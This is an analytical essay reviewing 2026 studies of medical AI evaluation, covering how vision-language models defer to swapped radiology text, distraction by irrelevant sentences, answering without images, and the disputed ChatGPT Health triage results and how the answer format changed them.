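In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models on 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Half were normal and half showed one of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart. Each model had to say whether an X-ray was abnormal, given the image and its accompanying text. The researchers then swapped either the text or the image for one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the diagnosis of the patient whose image or text they had kept.

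| Model | Original image and text | Text only | Image only | Text swapped | Image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Swapping the text made every model in the table far less accurate than guessing, while swapping the image barely reduced accuracy. These results are the same finding, because both swaps pair an image from one class with text from the other and differ only in which of the two sets the correct answer. The last two columns should therefore add up to about 1, and they do. GPT-5's score of 0.82 with a swapped image means that it agreed with the text about 82% of the time when the text and the image conflicted, not that it coped well with the wrong X-ray.

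The models behaved almost as if they had no image. A model that used only the text, and was right 83% of the time with the original text, would be right 17% of the time when the text was swapped for text from the opposite class. With swapped text, GPT-5 scored 18% and Gemini 3 Pro 17%. MedGemma, which has medical training, followed the text somewhat less and scored 28%.

### How many correct answers flipped

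Restrepo and colleagues also report a negative flip rate, which they define as the share of originally correct answers that become wrong:

negative flip rate = (answers that went from right to wrong) / (answers that were right to begin with)

The researchers report a rate of 0.660 for Gemini 3 Pro with swapped text. Its accuracy on the 1,000 cases fell from 0.83 to 0.17, so at least 660 of its 830 correct answers, or about 80%, must have become wrong. The reported rate fits only if the researchers divided by all 1,000 cases, which is how their earlier paper, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), defines it.

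Most of the other published rates are also consistent with dividing the number of flipped decisions by all cases. GPT-5's rate of 0.619 fits neither definition, because its accuracy fell so far that at least 0.65 of all cases, or 0.78 of the correct ones, must have flipped. The 2026 paper's estimate that roughly one third to two thirds of correct decisions flipped is therefore too low.

The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between models. Dividing by all cases makes a weak model look steadier because it has fewer correct answers to lose. Janus-Pro, the least accurate model with the original inputs, has a published rate of 0.313, equivalent to about 47% of its correct answers.

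### Whether following the text is a mistake

It is less surprising that models follow the text if it already states the diagnosis. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text in one place as a report of the radiologist's findings and in another as the patient's clinical history. The scores suggest that it often revealed the diagnosis. GPT-5 distinguished normal from abnormal X-rays 83% of the time without seeing them, which it could hardly have done from a reason for the examination such as "shortness of breath". The reference labels also came from software that reads radiology reports, so a model that followed the original report was following the source of the label.

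Deferring to the text can also be more accurate than relying on the image. Suppose the text points to the right answer 83% of the time, a model's own reading of the image is right 68% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the text is right in 26.6% of cases (0.83 × 0.32), and only the image reading is right in 11.6% (0.17 × 0.68). When they disagree, the text is right about 70% of the time. The experiment made the text wrong in every conflict, so deferring to it was bound to fail there, even though it works well in ordinary use.

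In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that models take the answer from the report. They had MedGemma-27B answer 14 yes/no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays, then replaced each image, usually with another X-ray of the same patient. Replacing the image changed 4.26% of answers when the prompt included the report and 20.94% when it didn't. Many answers should have stayed the same, because the new image often had the same label for the finding in question.

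In a smaller version of the test, with one question per image, the rate of changed answers was 1.4% with the full report and 10.3% with no report. When the researchers removed only the sentences about the finding in question, the rate rose to 11.6%. The presence of a long medical text therefore seems to matter less than whether it contains the answer.

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to an accurate report may be rational, because a report is an expert's reading of the image. Deferring becomes a problem when the report is wrong, and warning MedGemma-27B that the report might not describe the image barely affected how often its answers changed. Restrepo and colleagues also found that telling models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference. A radiologist who saw a normal X-ray with a report of a large effusion would probably check whether the report belonged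 to that patient, but a model limited to "yes" or "no" can't point out the mismatch.

### Earlier reports and draft notes

A fairer test uses text that a hospital might have before anyone has read the new image. Lee and colleagues built one from 240 MIMIC-CXR cases. A radiologist checked the main finding in each X-ray, changing the original label in 26 cases, and chose a plausible alternative finding. The researchers then gave ten models either accurate text or text rewritten to suggest the alternative. The table shows how often, on average across the models, an answer that was right from the image alone became wrong when the text was added.

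| Added text | Accurate version | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the examination | 31.3% | 45.6% |
| Report on an earlier X-ray | 28.1% | 60.9% |
| Draft note on the current X-ray | 13.3% | 78.1% |

The accurate versions are an essential comparison because they also turned many correct answers into wrong ones. This happened partly because the models were poor at the task, choosing the right finding from 12 options in only 8% to 36% of cases. Some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which any change to the prompt could undo. A genuine earlier report may also describe a problem that has since resolved. The effect of the misleading content itself is therefore closer to the difference between the columns, which is 14 points for the reason, 33 for the earlier report and 65 for the draft note.

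The direction of the errors is stronger evidence that the text misled the models. When misleading text turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the model chose the finding the text suggested 74.6% of the time. Random choice among the 11 wrong options would give 9%. With misleading images, such as another patient's earlier X-ray, the figure was 17.6%, though those images may have suggested the wrong finding less clearly than the text did.

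Newer models also have this weakness. GPT-5.5 identified the finding in 30.4% of cases from the image alone, in 70.8% with an accurate draft and in 10.8% with a misleading one. Accurate drafts raised accuracy by 40.4 points and misleading ones lowered it by 19.6, so at these rates attaching drafts would raise average accuracy unless more than two thirds of them were misleading.

That makes deferring to drafts look sensible, but a model that defers is useless to a hospital that wants a second reader to catch errors in them. In a small trial, a prompt that alerted GPT-5.5 to possible conflicts reduced the number of answers spoiled by misleading text, so better instructions may help some models, though they did little in the other two studies.

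### Irrelevant history and reworded requests

Restrepo and colleagues also tested whether models could ignore a patient's unrelated history. They had GPT-5 write up to five earlier reports for each patient and placed them before the current image and text. They measured how well the models' answers agreed across four versions of the request: a plain question, a role-play instruction, a formal consultation request and a checklist. The table gives this agreement as Fleiss' kappa for both the text-swapping and the history experiments.

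| Model | Accuracy, no history | Accuracy, five reports | Kappa, swapping experiment | Kappa, history experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.753 | 0.947 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.762 | 0.964 |
| MedGemma | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.654 | 0.671 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.391 | 0.232 |

The strongest models' scores barely dropped, while LLaVA 1.5's fell by 13 points. Medical training did not reliably prevent a drop, since the newer MedGemma 1.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

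One of the five added reports was relevant, however. It described an earlier chest X-ray with the opposite result, while the other four covered the brain, abdomen, wrist and knee. Radiologists routinely consult earlier chest X-rays, so it is more reasonable for a model to give that report some weight than to be swayed by one about a knee. The researchers also added only normal reports to abnormal X-rays and only abnormal reports to normal ones. The experiment therefore measures the effect of consistently misleading history, which is probably worse than the effect of a typical record.

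The prompts also included the current text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could tell it from old text, but this doesn't show that they would ignore the history if they had to rely on the image.

Their high kappas call for the same caution, since a model can agree with itself across prompts by copying the report. The four prompt versions may not have been equivalent either, because the paper uses the same label for the role-play prompt and the one that told models to prioritize the image. Still, the weakest result, Janus-Pro's kappa of 0.046 in the swapping experiment, is hard to excuse because it is barely better than chance.

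### Distracting sentences in exam questions

Irrelevant sentences can also mislead text-only models. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a clinically useless sentence for each of a set of US medical licensing exam questions. Each sentence contained a term from one of the wrong answers. Some used the term in a non-medical sense, such as a patient's zodiac sign being Cancer, while others applied it to someone other than the patient, such as an aunt's friend with low blood sugar.

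Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 17.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of sentence. Commercial models lost just under 4 points on average, compared with about 11 for general open models and 9 to 10 for medical ones. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

In one question about a boy with painful urination and red urine, an added sentence mentioned his joke that a novel's plot was "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o's response described the joke as a hint and chose a single-stranded DNA virus, while noting that the virus doesn't usually cause such infections. Treating an odd remark as a clue is reasonable in an exam, because question writers rarely include a sentence for no reason, but not with real patients, who mention many things unrelated to their illness.

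Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that language models lack the mechanisms to separate relevant from irrelevant information. Losses of about 4 points in the better models don't support such a strong conclusion, particularly without doctors' scores on the same questions. The study also didn't test neutral sentences, so some of the loss could come from adding any sentence at all.

*EXCISE* (2026) partly fills that gap by comparing distracting sentences with each other. Its authors chose a wrong answer to promote, then a phrasing that promoted it. Each choice lowered accuracy by a further 3.5 to 6.1 points compared with choosing at random, so the effect of a distracting sentence depends partly on its content. Two doctoral students in epidemiology reviewed 100 of the questions and found none in which the added sentence changed the right answer or would count as evidence for a clinician. Because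 the sentences were selected this way, the results are closer to a bad case than a typical one.

Even accurate reference text can lower accuracy. When Vishwanath and colleagues added passages from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, accuracy changed by between −10.3 and +1.9 points. They suggest that retrieved text distracts models in the same way as the useless sentences. The evidence for a shared cause is weak, because the accuracy a model lost with one kind of text explained less than a fifth of the variation in what it lost with the other. Retrieval is also less likely to help with exam questions, because models have already learned much of the material. It might help more with a question about a new drug.

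### Answering without the image

If the text contains enough clues, a model may answer a question about an image without using the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from illustrated quiz questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*.

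Many of these questions describe the patient in detail, so a good doctor might also answer some of them without the image. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without them because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response even though it counts as wrong on the test.

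Some of the remaining clues were in the answer options. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%. The model may have learned which diagnoses tend to appear together in such lists, or memorised the published questions.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a failure to combine image and text. However, the new images may have been harder to read. GPT-5 also still chose the answer matching the new image about half the time, far more often than the 18% in the experiment with swapped text, where the text often stated a diagnosis.

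Models can fail to base their answers on a chest X-ray even when there is no report to copy. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models 2,548 yes/no questions about MIMIC-CXR images. One model answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Four others used the image, but when the researchers substituted an X-ray with the opposite label, they left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged.

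Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, use the term "mirage reasoning" for confident descriptions of images that nobody supplied. They asked models 200 questions about missing images, and every model described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it often named a disease, such as melanoma or a heart attack. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example in which InternVL3-38B gave the pituitary gland as the origin of a mass whether it received a related image, an unrelated image or a blank one.

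It is harder to tell whether a model has used an image that is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without the image and treats very similar responses as a sign of a mirage. But a model could examine a normal X-ray properly and reach the same answer it would have guessed without it. Swapping in an image with a different correct answer is a better test.

Asadi and colleagues also found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, when tested on six benchmarks without the images. This ratio overstates how well the models can answer from the text alone, because it includes correct guesses. On a yes/no test, a model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them still keeps 67% of its accuracy.

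One of their experiments avoids this problem. They trained a small text-only model on the questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on questions held back from training. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, much as an image model can learn a hospital's markers. This shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without being able to read X-rays, but it doesn't show that other models use the same patterns.

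Removing the questions that models can answer without images is only a partial remedy. Asadi and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, discarding any question that at least one of three models got right without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. On the microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The low score is partly a result of the filtering, which kept only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, including those where the text pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

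## How the format of a test changes the measured result

In 2026, researchers disagreed about how much the answer format and scoring rule explained an alarming finding about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service.

### The ChatGPT Health study

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, days after its launch, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They used two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective data, such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care.

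Every prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence percentage and one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

The model had to choose a letter using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask a question first. Three physicians had set the correct level for each vignette using clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half, the edge cases, had two acceptable adjacent levels.

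The main finding was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the physicians' standard called for. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that patients could safely monitor at home. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a statement from the researchers' institution, gave the under-triage rate as more than half of the cases that required emergency care. DHInsights (2026) reported it as 52%.

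### Which emergencies produced the 51.6%

Only four vignettes had D as the single correct answer. They covered an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Each vignette had 16 variants, which made 64 responses, and ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of them.

| Emergencies counted | Under-triaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 28 of 32 | 87.5% |
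| DKA | 5 of 32 | 15.6% |
| Asthma and DKA | 33 of 64 | 51.6% |
| Asthma, DKA and four textbook emergencies | 33 of 192 | 17.2% |

The textbook emergencies were a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the service on these on 27 January, possibly using a different build, and it got all 128 responses right. They reported these results separately. The combined miss rate of 17.2% is no better an estimate of how often the service misses emergencies, because it also depends on which conditions the researchers chose.

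The 16 variants add less information than their number suggests because they repeat nearly the same case, and a peer reviewer pointed out that most of the changes barely affected the answers. The study provides good evidence that ChatGPT Health mishandled one asthma case in this format, but very little evidence about how it handles emergencies in general.

That asthma case was still worrying. In the version with objective data, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The patient had low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, which Ramaswamy and colleagues describe as a sign of impending respiratory failure. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health identified some of the danger but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

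### Friends and relatives who play down the symptoms

The study also reported an odds ratio of 11.7 for anchoring, its term for the effect of a friend or relative minimising the symptoms. This ratio measures any change from the vignette's baseline answer, in either direction, and only in edge cases, so it doesn't mean that the odds of less urgent advice rose nearly twelvefold. The answer changed in 32 of 240 responses with a minimising statement and 8 of 240 without one. Of these 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care.

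The odds ratio calculated directly from those counts is about 4.5, or (32/208)/(8/232). The published figure comes from a statistical model that compares responses to the same case. This method gives a higher ratio when some cases change much more easily than others.

Most of the changes were also acceptable by the study's standard. Only 3 of the 480 edge-case responses recommended less urgent care than the physicians considered safe. In cases with a single correct answer of C or D, under-triage was less common with the minimising statement (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The statement affected borderline decisions, but this experiment doesn't show that it made ChatGPT Health miss more emergencies.

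ChatGPT Health can also display a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line, and errors in displaying it are harder to attribute to the four-letter scale. For a patient with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses without objective data and in none of the 16 with normal laboratory results. Normal results don't make such a patient safe. The banner was clearly unreliable, but objective data did not always suppress it. In another vignette, it appeared in all 16 responses with objective data and in 7 of 16 without.

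### Objections to the forced letter

Before publication, a peer reviewer raised the main objection, which was that patients were unlikely to write such prompts. The reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely, then matching its answers to the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had used one template without testing alternatives, and that a forced choice made the scoring reproducible. They listed the format as a limitation, but argued that error rates in real use would probably be at least as high because patients give less complete and less orderly information.

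That argument is based on only one difference between the test and real use. Incomplete information could cause more errors in real use, but the chance to ask questions could prevent some. The net effect has to be measured.

After publication, a member of OpenAI's health team wrote on X that OpenAI had rerun the evaluation and let the model respond naturally. According to the post, which Kucharski quotes in *Benchmark bickering*, the model asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases. That suggests the original format suppressed a useful behaviour, but the quoted passage doesn't include how often the model gave the right advice once its questions were answered.

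Ramaswamy's group does not seem to have published a reply to the independent replication, so its response to the reviewer is still its clearest defence of the format.

### An asthma case answered with a letter or in sentences

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran two experiments on the effect of format. In the first, they gave five models 17 scenarios they had written with help from language models. In one condition, the prompts had the original study's restrictions. In the other, the prompts were ordinary patient messages that the models could answer freely, and two language models, acting as judges, converted the free-text answers into letters. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the restrictions and 70.1% without them.

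The effect was largest for an asthma case in which the researchers changed only the answer format and ran each version 25 times. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
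| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The first three models consistently recommended emergency care when they answered in sentences, but usually chose a less urgent option when they had to answer with a letter. Other restrictions, such as the word limit and the ban on clarifying questions, had no comparable effect.

This failure depended on the combination of letter format, model and wording, not on the forced letter alone. Given the same asthma case in a very short patient message, all five models chose the emergency letter every time. With a longer message, they chose it in 12 of 25 runs.

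The effect could also go the other way. On the original study's asthma vignette without objective data, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 variants when it had to pick a letter. When the researchers removed the restrictions, the judges scored its advice one level below emergency care in both runs.

### The original vignettes in four formats

The second experiment is a closer replication. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the baseline variant of all 60 original vignettes, which contains no minimising statement or obstacle to care. They presented each vignette in its original wording and rewritten in a patient's style with the same clinical facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the urgency or content. They counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the original study's acceptable range.

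| Wording | Answer format | Accuracy, 60 vignettes | Under-triage, 4 emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points, but the highest rate of emergency under-triage was three times the lowest. Reporting only overall accuracy in a benchmark would hide most of the effect on emergencies.

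The paper reports statistically significant differences between the patient-style formats and the original prompt. However, its significance tests treat each combination of model and vignette as independent, although all six models answered the same 60 vignettes, so the p-values are probably too small.

The next table shows how often the answer was to go to the emergency room immediately. The ChatGPT Health column covers all 16 variants from the original study, and the other columns combine the six models in the replication. A range means the two judges scored the same responses differently.

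| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Original wording, free text | Patient-style, free text | Patient-style, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA with objective data | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 1–5 of 6 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with objective data | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 5–6 of 6 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
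| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Every patient-style response that the judges scored as under-triage received a C, which means "within 24 to 48 hours". For DKA without objective data, the models typically recommended checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no level for "today", and the judges scored the main recommendation rather than the backup plan, so they often rounded this advice down to a C.

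That rounding was inconsistent. For the original DKA wording without objective data, one judge counted one of six free-text responses as emergency advice, while the other counted five. Across all four emergency vignettes in that format, the under-triage rate would have been 46% using the first judge alone and 25% using the second alone.

Conditional advice was common throughout the experiment. About 60% of the patient-style free-text responses said that whether the patient needed more urgent care depended on missing information, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches. A conditional plan might work well for a patient who has a glucose meter and follows the plan, but someone who remembers only "be seen today" could wait hours for an appointment.

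In another test, the researchers added a long instruction to reason as a frontline clinician and distinguish how serious a condition is from how urgent it is. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% on the patient-style messages, compared with 74.2% in free text without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%, compared with 80.8%. The paper emphasises the gains, but the instruction appears to have helped one model and harmed the other. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain.

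Scoring also introduced errors here, because an early version of the scoring program could not handle some text formatting and recorded over-triage that had not occurred. The researchers fixed the program before reporting these figures.

### Why the two experiments disagreed

Free text was 6.4 points better than the restricted format in the first experiment and 3.1 points worse in the second. An earlier version of the paper included only the first experiment and was titled *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI*. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since withdrawn the general claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage and changed "not model capability" in the title to "not only model capability".

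They give three reasons for the reversal. The first experiment used different cases, and its shortest messages left out objective measurements. It also removed the system prompt, the model's background instructions, at the same time as the answer restrictions. Finally, judges had to convert free-text answers into letters, which could lose information.

They consider the last reason the most important, but it doesn't explain why the experiments disagreed. Judges converted the free-text answers in both experiments, while a program read the forced letters directly. Conversion can explain why free text scored badly in the second experiment, but some other difference must explain why it did well in the first.

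Differences between the cases are a more likely explanation. In the first experiment, the patient with DKA had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing rapidly. In the original study, the patient was thirsty and slightly nauseated but could keep down small sips of water. When a case is obviously severe, models can just tell the patient to go to the emergency department, which is easy to score. When the severity is less obvious, they are more likely to give conditional advice, which is hard to place on a four-level scale.

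### What the replication cannot separate

The second experiment shows that the measured result depends on format, but it doesn't show whether the format changed the advice or only the score. The paper's discussion refers to "identical advice" that scores differently as prose and as a letter, but the model gave a new response in each format, and nobody scored the same response both ways. A model that has to choose between C and D may decide differently from one that can recommend a blood test first.

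The formats differed in more than the letter. The original prompt asked for an explanation and a confidence figure, but the patient-style letter format allowed neither. A better test would have each model write its advice and then choose the letter that best matched it. Clinicians would rate the written advice separately.

Format also does not fully explain ChatGPT Health's results. With the original prompt, the six models chose emergency care every time for asthma with objective data, while ChatGPT Health chose it in only 3 of 16 variants. The six models saw only the baseline variant, but ChatGPT Health got that one wrong too, so its weakness on this case must have come at least partly from the model or how OpenAI had configured it. The original study's log lists the underlying model as gpt-5-mini, which may have been weaker than the models in the replication.

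Comparing the replication's under-triage rate of 16.7% with the original 51.6% exaggerates the difference, because the original rate covers all 16 variants. On the baseline variants alone, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies, or 25%. But 25% may understate how often it under-triages, because for asthma without objective data, it chose emergency care in the baseline variant but none of the other 15.

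Part of the dispute is about the correct answer rather than the format. A physician on the replication team reviewed a sample of difficult responses and rated 20 of 23 as safe. The physician also disagreed that emergency care was the only defensible advice for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy's three physicians had worked from guidelines and agreed closely (κ = 0.90). If C were acceptable for both asthma vignettes, 28 of the original 33 errors would no longer count as errors. The headline result therefore depends heavily on one clinical judgement, although one physician's opinion is not enough to overturn the original standard, particularly for the version with low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide.

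### Where the format effect appears inside a model

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a test's format changes how a model processes the case or how it selects an answer. They used Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect. The patient-style text stayed the same, and only the letter version ended with a block of answer instructions.

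A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break each list into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features respond to recognisable material, such as medical text. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the features whether the correct answer included emergency care.

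In both formats, the selected medical features were active while the models processed the case. Probes using the case text distinguished the emergency cases with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and the formats did not differ significantly. At the last token before the models chose a letter, however, the medical features were inactive and the probes worked less well. Most of the activity at that token came from features associated with the answer instructions.

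The researchers estimated how much each feature directly raised or lowered the score of a letter:

contribution = (activity of the feature) × (how strongly the feature points towards the letter)

In both Gemma models, the medical features contributed zero, while features that were most active on the answer instructions accounted for over 91% of the total. An inactive feature must contribute zero under this formula, so the zero adds no evidence beyond the fact that the medical features were inactive. Medical information could still affect the answer through features that the researchers did not classify as medical.

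These results suggest that the format mainly affects processing near the point where the model selects an answer. They don't prove it, because a probe can find information that the model never uses, as with hospital signatures in image models. The researchers describe their findings as correlates and leave open the possibility that the format changes other parts of the model's processing.

The direction of the effect differed between models. With patient-style messages, free text raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 16.7 points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 10.0. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's by 6.7 points, though that difference could be due to chance. A simple preference for one letter position did not explain the results, although shuffling the answer options brought Gemma 3 4B's accuracy back to about its free-text level.

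Conditional advice explains less of the effect in these models than it may in the larger ones. When the researchers added a fifth category, "deferred", for responses that depended on missing information, it accounted for little of the difference between formats. Most differences were between neighbouring levels of urgency. There is therefore no standard correction for converting a multiple-choice score into a free-text one.

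### Other systems in the same format

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a platform for physicians that uses retrieved medical evidence. Two of the researchers, Omar and Klang, had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study.

| Measure | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency under-triage, all | 51.6% | 12.5% |
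| With objective data | 56.2% | 0% |
| Symptoms only | 46.9% | 25% |
| Over-triage of cases suitable for home | 64.8% | 68.0% |

Both systems received the same prompts, so the format alone can't explain why ChatGPT Health missed about four times as many emergencies as OpenEvidence. The two systems over-triaged home cases at similar rates, which suggests that OpenEvidence was not just recommending more urgent care for everyone. But the emergency results come from one asthma scenario and one DKA scenario, so they don't establish that OpenEvidence is safer in general.

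OpenEvidence declined to choose a level in 65 of 960 responses, all for less urgent cases without objective data. For cases with a single correct answer, Jia and colleagues excluded these refusals and found that it was correct in 71.3% of the remaining 449 responses. Counting the 31 excluded responses as errors would lower this to about 67%, close to ChatGPT Health's 66.2%. Refusing to guess may be sensible, but it leaves a patient who needs advice without it. Reporting refusals separately, as Jia and colleagues do, avoids treating them as either right or wrong.

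Anchoring also varied between systems. Minimising statements had no detectable effect on OpenEvidence (odds ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.88). In the first experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care for DKA without objective data in all 16 variants. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in all eight variants without a minimising statement, but in only one of the eight that included such a statement. This is a small test of one case, but it shows that anchoring can change a model's recommendation even in a clear emergency, which the ChatGPT Health study did not find.

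Asking a model to rate its confidence does little to identify its errors. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% when it was correct and 76.1% when it was wrong, and the link between confidence and correctness disappeared when the researchers compared responses to the same case. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which also used a four-level scale, found that the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of the available ratings, including those for all 23 under-triaged emergencies.

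### When people use the models themselves

None of these tests involved a person seeking advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. For each written medical scenario, participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their decision. The researchers assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Those with a chatbot could send it as many messages as they liked. Most participants completed two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

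The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how often the models named at least one relevant condition on their own and in conversation with a participant. The last column shows how often they chose the right course of action on their own.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
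| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Across all groups, participants chose the right course of action in about 43% of cases, and no group using a model differed significantly from the control group.

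The models mentioned a relevant condition less often when they depended on a participant's description, and participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than the models at separating relevant conditions from irrelevant ones.

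Incomplete questions explain some of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of these the participant mentioned more symptoms later. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a republished New York Times article, describes a participant who reported severe stomach pain but left out details of its severity, location and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario was about gallstones.

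CNA reports that user error seemed to cause about half the mistakes. The figure of 16 out of 30 doesn't quite show that, because it counts every conversation that began with incomplete information, whether or not it ended in a mistake. Bean also questions whether users should be held responsible, since a doctor would ask for missing details.

Two participants sent similar messages about a headache caused by bleeding around the brain. One model response advised lying down in a dark room, and the other correctly advised emergency care. Bean attributes such differences to very small changes in wording. That may be right, but with only one response to each message, the difference could also be random.

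Other tests did not predict these results well. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on medical exam questions than participants did in the trial, but the two scores were largely uncorrelated. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients got better results than real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated.

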